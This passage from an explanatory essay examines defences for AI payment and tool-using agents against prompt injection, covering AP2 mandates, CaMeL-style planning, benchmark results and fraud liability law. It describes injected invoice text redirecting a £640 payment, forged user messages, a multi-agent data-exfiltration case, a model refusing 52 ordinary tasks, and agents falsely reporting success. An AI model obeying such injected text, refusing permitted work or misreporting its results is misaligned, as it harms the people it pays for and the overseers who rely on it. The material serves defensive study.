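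(Anyone implementing the limit has to be careful about units. The documentation defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but its own example gives 100.50. A verifier that took 5,000 to mean dollars would let the agent spend a hundred times what the user intended.)

The different payee shows why it helps to have two parties checking. Suppose that hidden text sends the agent to a dishonest shop. The shop is supposed to refuse the order because it isn't on the user's list, but it has an incentive to skip the check. The credential provider, which gains nothing from the fraud, checks the payee against the list in the payment mandate and finds it missing. The same comparison would have saved the small firm its £640. AP2 adds a signature that can be traced to the user, and has a party other than the agent make the comparison.

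AP2 makes the constraints field optional and requires verifiers to evaluate each constraint they find, so if the list is empty, no constraint check can fail. The agent could buy an $800 lens from a stranger with every signature and hash correct. The user could still have limited the purchase directly, since an open payment mandate may state a particular payee or amount that the closed one has to repeat. If she fixed no such values, a strict verifier could refuse the mandate only because it lacks a reference to its checkout mandate, which AP2 requires as a constraint. But a list containing only that reference would satisfy the requirement without limiting the price or the payee.

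By contrast, a merchant constraint that lists no merchants always fails, so it blocks every purchase. Leaving the constraint out allows purchases from any merchant, and a developer could easily confuse the two.

A mandate could realistically lack a constraint because the agent, rather than the user, drafts it based on what it thinks the user wants. AP2 doesn't specify how the agent should do this. The camera and its two prices come from an attack by Aviv and colleagues, in which a dishonest shop induces the agent to draft a mandate with an $80 ceiling and no list of payees. If the user signs that draft, the $80 checkout is valid.

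### An agent that might be an attacker

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and concludes that everyone must treat every language model and agent as a potential attacker. This includes the user's own shopping agent, however good its credentials are.

The protocol therefore relies on the constraints to limit the damage when a shop deceives the agent, rather than trying to prevent the deception. Its designers expect that prompt injection will sometimes lead an agent to choose malicious products or make poor purchases. The size of the worst case depends on what the user signs. For the camera, the most she should lose is $50, and the money should go only to Northgate. If she had signed a mandate for $1,000 of groceries from any shop, a deceived agent could waste all $1,000 without exceeding its authority.

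I think the design's modest aim is a strength because the limit holds even if nobody finds a reliable way to stop prompt injection. The designers don't have to predict how an attacker will word the hidden text. Schneier made this argument for watching the payment instead of the criminal's methods.

The protocol is weaker against an agent that uses the same mandate twice. A deceived agent might sign two closed mandates for two $49 cameras, each within the $50 limit, and spend $98. AP2 makes the shopping agent chiefly responsible for preventing this. The agent must not sign a second purchase until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. This is an odd choice, because the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker. The documentation suggests keeping the agent's key behind deterministic code that inspects each closed mandate before signing it. Credential providers, card networks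 and processors may also reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

### What Mastercard and EMVCo add

Mastercard announced a closely related specification, Verifiable Intent, on 5 March 2026. It developed the specification with Google and designed it to work with AP2 and with other protocols. Its main contribution is a chain of signatures that starts with the cardholder's identity. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft numbered 0.1, sets out three layers:

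| Layer | Who signs | What the signature covers | Typical lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The credential provider | The cardholder's identity and the key on her device | About a year |
| 2 | The user's device | The user's limits and the agent's key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3 | The agent | The finished purchase | About five minutes |

A verifier can trace a purchase back through three layers. The agent's key signed the purchase, the user's device specified that key and set its limits, and the credential provider vouched for the device. The agent splits its own layer, the third, in two so that the card network gets the payment values and the merchant gets the basket. A shared hash links the two parts, as in AP2. If the user is present, she signs the final values herself, so the third layer isn't needed, and her approval is valid for about 15 minutes.

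AP2 permits a similar chain but also lets a merchant rely on the agent's supplier. Verifiable Intent ties the approval to a particular cardholder, which addresses the objection that a bank needs to know who agreed to pay.

In the announcement, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) asks how anyone can know that an agent is doing "exactly what we asked". The checks in the specification cover only part of what a user asks for. In one example, a user requests a tennis racket and some balls, for under $300, from Tennis Warehouse. Machines check the amount, payee and merchant at the time of purchase, but the product's name, brand, colour and size are included only for information. A racket of the wrong size could therefore pass every check, although the record would help the user show afterwards what she had asked for.

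Both designs have trouble with limits that cover several purchases. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a consumer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. Suppose the agent makes three purchases of $70 and then one of $100. Each is well below $300, but they total $310, and a verifier who sees only the last purchase can't tell that the agent has exceeded the limit. AP2 defines a budget constraint that requires the verifier to add up what the agent has already spent under the mandate. Somebody has to keep that running total, and everybody who relies on it has to see the same figure.

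EMVCo, the body that maintains the technical specifications for chip cards, proposed a solution called Intent Services on 1 September 2026 (EMVCo, 2026). It is a shared layer in which the parties to card payments can register what a consumer authorised, look it up, and update it before, during and after a purchase. In the grocery example, the service could record that the agent had spent $210, and the issuer could refuse the fourth purchase. It could also show that the consumer had cancelled the arrangement, or help the parties handle events after a sale. EMVCo presents this as a complement to the signatures in Verifiable Intent. A signature proves what the consumer approved at one moment, and the shared record shows how much of that approval is left.

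A shared record creates two new problems. If the agent has spent $210 and sends orders for $80 to two shops at the same moment, each order fits the budget, but together they bring the total to $370. To prevent this, the service would have to set money aside for one order before answering the other. The service would also hold a history of what people had told their agents to buy, even though AP2 and Verifiable Intent are designed to show each party as little as possible.

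Intent Services are still a proposal. EMVCo took public comments on the draft until 30 September, and nobody has to adopt it. In Digital Transactions' *EMVCo's Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026), the payments consultant Eric Grover welcomed the effort but said that reaching technical agreement across competing card networks is "notoriously slow and highly political".

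### Deleting files, sending mail and deploying code

The basic idea can apply beyond payments. AP2 describes a general procedure in which an agent asks to do something, the system that would do it requires proof of approval, and the agent presents a mandate. AP2 applies this procedure only to payments, but it allows others to define new kinds of mandate and constraint. Anyone who defines a constraint must specify its name, its fields and the rule for evaluating it.

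An agent usually acts by calling a tool with arguments. To delete a folder, for example, it might call a tool named "delete" with the folder's path. An approval for one such call could take this form:

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}_x(f, g, n, t)$$

Here $f$ is the tool, $g$ is its arguments, $n$ is a number that the system accepts only once, and $t$ is the time the approval expires. If hidden text makes the agent ask for a different folder, $g$ changes and the signature no longer matches.

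OAuth's rich authorisation requests offer a way to build something similar from an existing standard. An ordinary OAuth token might grant permission to "manage files". With the extension, the agent's request contains structured details, such as:

- type: file deletion
- action: delete
- location: the company's file server
- identifier: /projects/old-website

The authorisation server can show these details to the user and attach them to the token, and the file server compares them with the agent's request. The details alone don't limit the token to one use, so the file server would also need to record which approvals the agent had already used.

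This method suits payments unusually well, because the amount and the payee describe most of what a payment does. The arguments of other tools can reveal much less. The path /projects/old-website might be a link to a folder that the company still uses, or a colleague might have moved current work there since the user approved the deletion. An agent might ask to deploy the branch "main", but that name refers to whichever version is newest at the time. The effect of an email containing only the word "Agreed" depends on what the other party proposed earlier in the thread.

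A draft submitted to the IETF raises this problem for Verifiable Intent, whose limits can authorise what an agent intends to do but don't tie the action to the state of the world when it happens. The camera purchase partly avoids the problem because the merchant writes out and signs the final basket before anybody approves it. A file server could similarly sign a list of the 214 files that a deletion would remove, with a hash of each. The user would approve that list, and the server would refuse to go ahead if any of the files had changed. For code, the approval could name an exact version by its hash instead of a branch.

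That determines which code the agent will deploy, but not what the code will do when it runs. An engineer who approves a version by its hash is approving a string of about 40 characters. She has to read or test the code to learn its effect, because no list of arguments can show it.

The check also has to be somewhere the agent can't avoid it. A shopping agent needs the credential provider to release the money, so it can't skip the provider's check. An agent working on the user's computer may have a command line as well as the delete tool. Even if the delete tool requires a signed approval, the agent can still delete the folder from the command line, unless somebody has blocked it from doing so.

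In a long task, an instruction may also pass through several agents and tools before it is carried out. Another IETF draft warns that the instruction's limits can weaken or change as each agent or tool translates it for the next, and that an attacker can substitute a different command along the way. The current version of AP2 does not cover passing mandates from one shopping agent to another.

Some developers approve an agent's purpose instead of each call it makes. Databricks, a data software company, describes a product, Omnigent, that compares an agent's actions with a declared intent. In the company's example, an injected instruction directs the agent to grant somebody access to data. Omnigent blocks the grant because it falls outside the declared intent, even though the agent's identity has permission to make it. When the agent attempts to change a dashboard, as the user asked, Omnigent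 pauses the change until a person approves it.

The agent may draft the declared intent, but a person has to approve it, because hidden text could cause the agent to draft a very broad one. For agents that run without supervision, the developers fix the intent when they design the agent. This suits an agent that pays invoices or updates one dashboard, but it is harder to apply to a general assistant, because nobody knows in advance what its user will ask for.

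## The case for protecting the agent's decision

A mandate protects an order only from the moment somebody signs it, so if hidden text has already misled the agent, the signature preserves the mistake. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) argues that AP2's signatures bind the transaction but not the decision that produced it, and proposes an added defence called A-VIP. Limits signed in advance cap the loss but don't stop the agent from choosing badly within them. People who hold this view want to keep untrusted text from steering the agent before it asks anybody to sign, a problem that predates language models.

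### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to files in a system directory called SYSX so that it could store statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed that name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

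Checking the compiler's identity could not have helped, because the operating system had already identified the program making the request. Checking the user's permissions would have protected the bills, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics, since ordinary users weren't supposed to be able to write to that file. Hardy also considers having the compiler reject suspicious file names, but the billing file wasn't the only sensitive one, and some people could legitimately ask for output in SYSX.

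Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and no way to keep them apart. Security engineers now call a program a "confused deputy" when someone induces it to use its legitimate authority on behalf of a person not entitled to that authority. Tymshare first tried a new command that let a program specify which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two.

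Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another with the request for debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to supply, and typing the file's name would not grant access.

The invoice agent is in the same position as the compiler, because its permission to spend the firm's money comes from the owner and the account number comes from the fraudster. Under Hardy's scheme, the owner would give the agent a separate capability to pay each supplier, so an account number in an invoice would carry no authority. That would keep the £640 from the fraudster, although hidden text might still cause the agent to pay the wrong supplier. Hardy's compiler was ordinary code, so its programmer could specify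 once which capability went with which output, whereas a language model chooses each time, after reading the invoice.

### Why a language model is easy to confuse

Web developers solved a similar problem in SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form that asks for, say, a surname. They send the command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database never treats the surname as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in the 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no such separation. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

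Developers can make successful prompt injection rarer by training a model to prioritize its principal's instructions, putting markers around outside text, or using a second model to look for attacks. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) objects in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a detector catching 99% of attacks is still a failure, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

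David C therefore recommends using ordinary code to limit what a confused model can do. One simple rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading text from some party should have only that party's privileges. Under this rule, an agent reading an invoice emailed to the small firm may do only what a stranger who emails the firm may do. This is safe, but it means the agent can't pay the invoice. More useful designs split the agent so that one part reads the invoice and another decides what to do.

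### Fixing the plan before reading the invoice

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) aim to make it impossible for untrusted text that an agent has taken in to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

In one of their patterns, the agent commits to a list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. Hidden text in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can still change the body of the email, which comes from the calendar. The same weakness would leave the invoice agent open to fraud. Its plan would be to read the invoice and pay it, so the fraudster would only need to change the account number.

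In 2023, Willison proposed a stronger separation using two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model processes untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers by placeholder, as in "send the document to address 1", without receiving the address itself. But hidden text can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, which ordinary software then fills in.

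CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described in 2025, addresses this by keeping a record of where each value came from. Suppose the owner asks the agent to pay this month's invoice from Harlow Print. The privileged model, which sees only that request and descriptions of the available tools, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
invoice = latest_invoice("Harlow Print")
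bill = quarantined_model("Find the amount and account number", invoice)
send_money(recipient=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program:

1. It fetches the invoice and labels it as coming from an outside email.
2. It gives the invoice to the quarantined model, which may only fill in an amount and an account number. The hidden text works, and the model returns £640 and the fraudster's account.
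3. It labels both values as derived from the email.
4. Before making the payment, it runs the rule for the payment tool, which examines the labels.

The labels spread from one value to the next. Write $D(v)$ for the set of sources behind a value $v$. If the program computes a new value from $x$ and $y$, then, in simplified form,

$$D(f(x, y)) = D(x) \cup D(y)$$

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of CaMeL, give a rule for payments under which neither the recipient nor the amount may be tainted, meaning derived from an untrusted source. If $W$ is the set of trusted sources, $p$ the payee and $a$ the amount, the interpreter allows the payment only if

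$$D(p) \cup D(a) \subseteq W$$

The outside email is not in $W$, so the payment fails. The rule doesn't depend on detecting the hidden text or knowing that the account belongs to a thief. Willison writes that CaMeL can prompt the user about an unknown recipient instead of refusing outright. In this case, the owner would see that the account number came from an email, which is more useful than seeing the number alone.

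The labels also record who may read a value, so a rule for the email tool can stop the agent from sending a private document to someone who is not allowed to read it.

The rule also rejects an honest invoice, because the printer's real account number would arrive by the same route. A better program would take the account number from the firm's supplier records and only the amount from the invoice. The owner would then relax the rule to accept an untrusted amount below £1,000. Hidden text could still inflate the payment but could not redirect it. This depends on the supplier records being trustworthy, so any account number that the agent copied into them from an earlier invoice has to keep its email label.

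This protection runs inside the firm's own software. When the bank receives an order for £640, it can't tell whether the account number came from the supplier records or a stranger's email, so it has to rely on the firm to have run the check.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Researchers usually measure these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel, and 35 attacker goals. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report a 67% completion rate for the original system.

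*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a version of AgentDojo in which one agent assigns work to several others. Each model faced 949 attacks with and without CaMeL protecting each agent. The table gives results for four of the five models. For Fable 5, the completion rates cover only 45 tasks, because the model refused the other 52 even without an attack.

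| Model | Successful attacks, no CaMeL | Successful attacks, CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |

For the older models, CaMeL stopped nearly all the successful attacks but roughly halved the amount of work they completed. The stronger models lost less, but they also had little or nothing to gain on this benchmark. GPT-5.5's usefulness fell by 13 points, although no attacks succeeded against it with or without CaMeL. The case for using CaMeL with such a model rests on attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because participants in a large public competition had successfully attacked every leading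 model tested.

These attack rates are also weak evidence about the £640 invoice. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with no rules about data, so they tested whether hidden text could make an agent take a step outside its plan. Without those rules, a planned payment to an altered account would have gone through.

Nikolaou and colleagues did switch the rules on, in a test with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and no attacks. Both CaMeL and their extension blocked six of the 16 banking tasks, all of which were legitimate requests from the user. The rule that stops the fraudster's account number would therefore also stop a good deal of ordinary banking, unless someone loosened it or approved the exceptions.

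Most of the other lost tasks in the work by Peters-Gill and colleagues failed because the model had to write code to handle a tool's answer before seeing one, and couldn't add a step if the answer required it. Sometimes an agent that was asked for data on one machine or period returned data on a similar one, and the program continued with the wrong data because it wasn't written to handle the substitution.

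### Handing over work and changing the plan

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another, such as when an agent that reads invoices sends an order to one that makes payments. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a system in which every agent ran CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to also email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both kept to their plans. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and sent the email.

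The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, divides the message in two. The receiving agent's planner gets the instruction, while anything derived from a tool is sent separately with its labels, and the planner can't read it. This stopped every attack in the benchmark but lowered GPT-5.5's task completion rate by another seven points.

The tracking still has gaps. Hidden text can influence which of the planner's branches a program runs. Suppose a program pays the supplier's second account if the invoice mentions a new office, and the first account otherwise. Both account numbers come from trusted records, but the invoice determines which one the program uses. CaMeL's interpreter can miss this kind of dependence and leave the result labelled as trusted.

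Fixed plans are even harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because the planner must allow in advance for windows and error messages that may never appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for such tasks average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) allows the plan to change. When an agent can't finish its part, it chooses a reason from a fixed list, and the planner sees only that reason, not the agent's own words. The planner then repairs the plan using a fixed set of operations, and the new plan must meet the same security rules as the old one. A malicious agent can lie about why it failed, but it can't dictate what happens next. With two GPT-5.6 models, Kaer blocked 92% and 88% of attacks, compared with 35% and 48% for a system with no defence.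 It completed about 65% of tasks without an attack.

Most attacks that still succeeded against Kaer came through unverified results. For example, an agent that reports success but returns the wrong account number never triggers a repair. Mallick and colleagues added a language model to check each result, which raised the share of attacks blocked from about 87% to 97% in their tests. However, this check again depends on a model's judgement of untrusted text.

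CaMeLoT addresses a different weakness in CaMeL, which detects a forbidden step only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the program into a map of every path it could take and check the map before anything runs. The check can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before an irreversible action. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as an example and tries again. This method could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 rules for tools that change something. The other six depend on facts known only when the program runs, such as who can currently read a shared file.

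### Who writes the rules

All of these designs need somebody to decide in advance which sources to trust and what each tool may do with them. In CaMeL, every tool has its own rule, written in code. Tallam and Miller expect a company with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules that nobody reviews as a whole. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any scheme that asks ordinary users to think about security policies.

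The firm's owner could probably manage one rule for payments, but a general assistant would need rules for email, files, calendars and any other tools its user installs. If the rules are too strict, the assistant keeps asking for approval, and users may start approving requests without thinking, as NIST warned. Tallam and Miller suggest sorting actions by risk. Reading public data would need only a basic check, moving a file might need a quick confirmation, and a wire transfer would need full checks and strong authentication. This seems sensible, but the owner would still have to approve every invoice.

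*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff of several large technology companies, also objects on practical grounds that designs like CaMeL add delay and require developers to restructure their applications. It proposes instead to authenticate each piece of text, wrap it in tags that show its source, and add security instructions to the model's prompt. This is easier to install, and the authentication can show who supplied the text. But the model still has to respect the tags, so the steps that depend on them lack the kind of guarantee CaMeL aims for.

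### When the agent needs to believe the document

Keeping documents away from the planner works less well when the plan is supposed to depend on them. An owner might tell the agent to do whatever the firm's accountant asks in this week's letter. CaMeL's planner can't read the letter, so it can't plan the work. If the system lets the agent follow instructions in the letter, an attacker can instruct the agent by forging one.

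Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that this problem is general. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The email need not contain a suspicious command. Whether the request is legitimate depends on whether the approval is real, and a defence that ignores everything in the email will also ignore a genuine approval. They draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy under which a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms include who is sending what to whom and on what authority. An attacker can make an improper action look proper by lying about any of these facts.

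Their theorem compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, Harlow Print really has changed banks and has emailed its new account number. In the other, a fraudster has sent the same email. Call everything the agent can observe $o$, and let $\pi(o)$ be the probability that it pays the new account. It makes the wrong choice with probability $\pi(o)$ if the email is fraudulent and $1 - \pi(o)$ if it is honest. These always sum to one:

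$$\pi(o) + (1 - \pi(o)) = 1$$

So at least one of the two error rates is 50% or more, whatever the agent's policy. For example, an agent that never pays new accounts avoids paying the fraudster but also always refuses the honest supplier.

The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can reproduce everything the agent sees in the honest case without contradicting anything the agent has verified. The second is that someone has already settled which action is right in each case. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they haven't shown that such a pair of cases exists in every deployment, and that further verification can let the agent tell the two apart. They expect such pairs to be common for fully autonomous agents because attackers can invent endless situations, while each method of verification covers only some of them.

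The theorem is not specific to language models. A human bookkeeper who has only the email faces the same problem. The title also overstates the result, since an agent can avoid the fraud by refusing, and the theorem shows only that refusing has a drawback.

The experiments show that false context easily misleads current models. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used one model to write and revise emails to an email assistant whose user had asked only for a task such as a summary. In 96.7% of 150 scenarios, the assistant, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, eventually sent a message the user hadn't authorized. Ordinary emails with false claims of approval had succeeded less than 1% of the time. The most common successful tactic was forging an earlier message from the user. Two commercial-style filters for detecting prompt injection did little better than chance, or worse, at distinguishing emails that falsely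 claimed authority from similar emails that didn't.

CaMeL has a partial defense against these attacks, although Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian did not test them against it. A message inside an email that was forged to look like the user's would still carry the email's label, so the planner would not treat it as the user's request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that isolation makes agents less useful, because a real message from the user forwarded in the same way would carry that label too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had already accepted much of this objection in 2025. They doubted that general-purpose agents could offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and they presented their designs as deliberate limits on what an agent can do.

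To verify a supplier's new bank account, the firm needs evidence that a fraudster can't forge. Somebody at the firm could telephone Harlow Print on the number in its old records. A digital signature would show who wrote the accountant's letter, and the owner could let that accountant's letters authorise a short list of actions. Both measures make the agent's decision safer by authenticating a person outside the firm, which a check on the agent's own credentials would not do.

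## The case for deciding who bears the loss

A phone call to Harlow Print takes the small firm a few minutes, and the owner will make it only if she expects to lose more by not calling. If the bank would refund a fraudulent payment, she has less reason to call and the bank has more reason to build its own check. Some lawyers and security writers, who expect every check to fail sometimes, therefore want the law to put the loss on whoever can best prevent it. That party can then find the right mix of identity checks, payment limits and controls on the agent.

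### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

Credit cards are again the usual example. Their issuers monitor transactions and care little who is holding the card. Schneier's October 2005 post *Scandinavian Attack Against Two-Factor Authentication* credits this to Congress, which made banks liable for all but the first $50 of fraudulent transactions. A bank that has to refund a stolen payment loses the same amount however the thief got the card, so it looks for any sign of fraud. Schneier expected little progress against identity theft until financial institutions were liable for all the losses it causes, not just their own.

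The post offers no evidence that the $50 rule caused the change, but a later episode fits the theory. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, recalls that the card industry shifted certain losses from counterfeit cards to whichever party had not adopted chip technology, which gave companies a strong incentive to upgrade. A chip shows that the card is genuine, not that the purchase looks normal. Liability seems to have pushed companies towards both checks, though no law required either.

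Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, wants the rules for agents' losses settled before disputes arise, and suggests that a loss could fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Suppose a fraudulent payment costs $L$ and a given payment has a chance $q$ of being fraudulent. Party $i$ can take a precaution that costs $c_i$ per payment and lowers the chance to $q_i$. The precaution is worth taking if

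$$c_i < (q - q_i)\,L$$

In an invented example, one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent and costs £640, so the average loss is 64p per invoice. The owner could telephone every supplier, which would stop all the fraud but take £2 worth of her time per invoice. The bank could run an automatic check on each new payee for 2p and stop half the fraud, saving 32p. If the owner bears the loss, she won't make the calls, because £2 is more than 64p, and the bank has no financial reason to spend its 2p. If the bank bears the loss, it runs the check. The owner could in principle pay the bank to run it, but small firms rarely negotiate their bank's terms.

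Real cases are harder because several parties can each prevent part of the loss. The agent's developer can keep hidden text away from the planning model, and the owner can decide whether the agent may pay new accounts. If the bank had to refund everything, the owner would have less reason to maintain her supplier list. Wagman's candidates for bearing the loss also include the merchant and the platform that ranked the options, and no current rule determines which of them must pay. The agent itself is not a candidate because it cannot be legally responsible under existing US law, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out.

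Wagman doubts that the companies now writing payment protocols will decide who bears the loss, because "every party at the table would prefer the loss to land somewhere else."

### The £640 invoice in UK law

UK rules give the owner of the small firm two possible ways to recover the £640 that her agent paid to the fraudster.

She could claim that the payment was unauthorised. Under regulation 67 of the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in a form agreed with the bank. The payer can consent in advance, so showing that she never saw this invoice isn't enough. If she did not consent, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day.

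The bank will argue that the owner consented to a series of payments, invoices under £1,000, and that this order arrived through the agreed channel with the agreed credential. She will reply that she consented to pay what the firm owed, and it owed the fraudster nothing. Abbasova, writing for RUSI, thinks that permission to settle an invoice doesn't necessarily extend to a payment the agent makes because of malicious instructions in that invoice. The owner's argument is stronger if she limited the agent to paying existing suppliers at verified bank details, and stronger still if she told the bank about that limit. It is weaker if she let the agent choose recipients, because this payment then looks much like the others she agreed to.

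Under regulation 75, if she denies authorising the payment, the bank has to prove that it authenticated the order, and its record that somebody used the right credential doesn't necessarily prove that she consented. Customers need a rule like this because good security can work against them in a dispute. Ari Heikkinen, a reader of Schneier's 2005 post, warned that a bank with a "very secure" system can insist that abuse is impossible and blame the customer. A signed mandate that the user can't disown would give a bank a similar argument.

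The owner's alternative is the compulsory reimbursement scheme for authorised push payment fraud, which began in October 2024. It covers consumers, charities and very small businesses, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks normally split the cost equally, so both have a reason to look for fraud. The receiving bank never sees the invoice, but it holds the fraudster's account and may notice that money leaves as soon as it arrives.

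But the scheme defines a scam as dishonest conduct that manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer" into sending money, and here the fraudster deceived software. According to Abbasova, the rules don't make clear how the definition applies in that case. The owner could therefore qualify under neither route if the bank successfully argues that she authorised the payment but nobody deceived her.

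This gap looks accidental. If a human bookkeeper had believed the false bank details, the firm could presumably have claimed, and there seems to be no good reason for the result to change because an agent was doing the same job. The Fraud Act 2006 already addresses a similar problem in criminal law by recognising false representations made to a machine, with or without a human at the other end. The reimbursement scheme could use similar wording, though banks would then have to cover fraud losses from whatever agents small firms chose to install, including ones that are very easy to deceive.

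### American business accounts

An American firm would have a harder time. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, governs most business transfers between bank accounts. Who bears the loss depends largely on whether the bank and its customer agreed on a "security procedure". Section 4A-201 defines this as a procedure for verifying that a payment order is the customer's, or for detecting errors in the order's transmission or content. The definition therefore covers checks on both the customer and the payment.

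Under section 4A-202, an order binds the firm if the firm authorised it or if the law of agency makes the firm responsible for it. Even an order that nobody authorised binds the firm if the two sides agreed on a procedure for verifying orders and:

- the procedure was a commercially reasonable way to guard against unauthorised orders
- the bank accepted the order in good faith and followed the procedure
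- the bank obeyed any written agreement or instruction from the firm restricting which orders it could accept

Under an exception in Section 4A-203, the bank still bears the loss if the firm proves that the order was not caused, even indirectly, by anyone the firm had entrusted with its payments, anyone who got into its payment systems, or anyone who obtained the means of breaching the procedure from a source the firm controlled. The exception would protect the firm against a thief who broke into the bank, but it probably wouldn't help with the invoice, because the fraudster worked through the firm's own agent.

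The other half of the definition, on errors, matters under section 4A-205. If the firm and the bank agreed on a procedure for catching a wrong payee, and the firm followed it but the bank didn't, the firm doesn't have to pay for an error that the procedure would have caught. This would protect the firm only if a court accepted that the agent's choice of the fraudster's account was an error of this kind.

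Two federal appeals courts have considered whether a bank's security procedure was commercially reasonable when thieves had the right credentials. In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves took about $589,000 from a small builder in Maine over seven days in May 2009, using an employee's password and the correct answers to her security questions. The bank blocked or recovered about $243,000. Its software had given the first payment a risk score of 790, while Patco's usual payments scored between 10 and 214. The thieves used a computer Patco had never used and sent the money to people Patco had never paid, but nobody at the bank acted on the score. The bank had also set the security questions to appear for every payment over $1, which gave malware on a customer's computer frequent chances to record the answers. The court held that the procedure was not commercially reasonable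 and sent the case back to the lower court.

In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), thieves sent $440,000 from a Missouri escrow company's account to Cyprus. BancorpSouth had offered the company "dual control", in which one employee enters a payment and another approves it, but the company had declined in writing. The court ruled for the bank. Under section 4A-202, a customer that refuses a reasonable procedure and agrees in writing to be bound by a weaker one generally bears the loss when a fraudulent payment passes the weaker one.

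Patco's argument would help a firm whose bank paid a new account despite a warning from the bank's software. *Choice Escrow* would help a bank that had offered to have the owner approve every new payee. An owner who installed an agent to avoid approving invoices might well refuse that offer and then lose the £640, or its equivalent in dollars.

Both cases involved orders that nobody at the customer had authorised. In the invoice example, the bank could avoid the question of whether its security was reasonable by arguing that the firm had authorised its agent to make such payments. The firm's best protection may again be the list of approved accounts, this time given to the bank as a written instruction. A bank that then paid an account not on the list would struggle to argue that the order bound the firm. But a bank can use the account agreement to limit which instructions it accepts, so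 the firm would need to check that its bank had agreed to follow the list.

### American consumers

For consumers, the equivalent rules are in Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. It treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. If someone steals the consumer's card or passcode and she tells the bank within two business days of finding out, she loses at most $50.

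This protection doesn't cover transfers by someone the consumer gave access to. The regulation's official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed. The consumer bears the full loss unless she has told the bank that transfers by that person are no longer authorised. If an agent counts as such a person, a customer who gives it her password takes a considerable risk. Beliūnas (2026) argues in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that Regulation E turns a shared password into a "liability transfer".

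How the rule applies depends on what went wrong. If the agent misunderstands an instruction and pays the wrong person, the case is close to that of the co-worker, and the consumer probably bears the loss. If a hacker steals the consumer's password from the company that runs the agent and uses it, the transfer should count as unauthorised because she never gave the hacker access.

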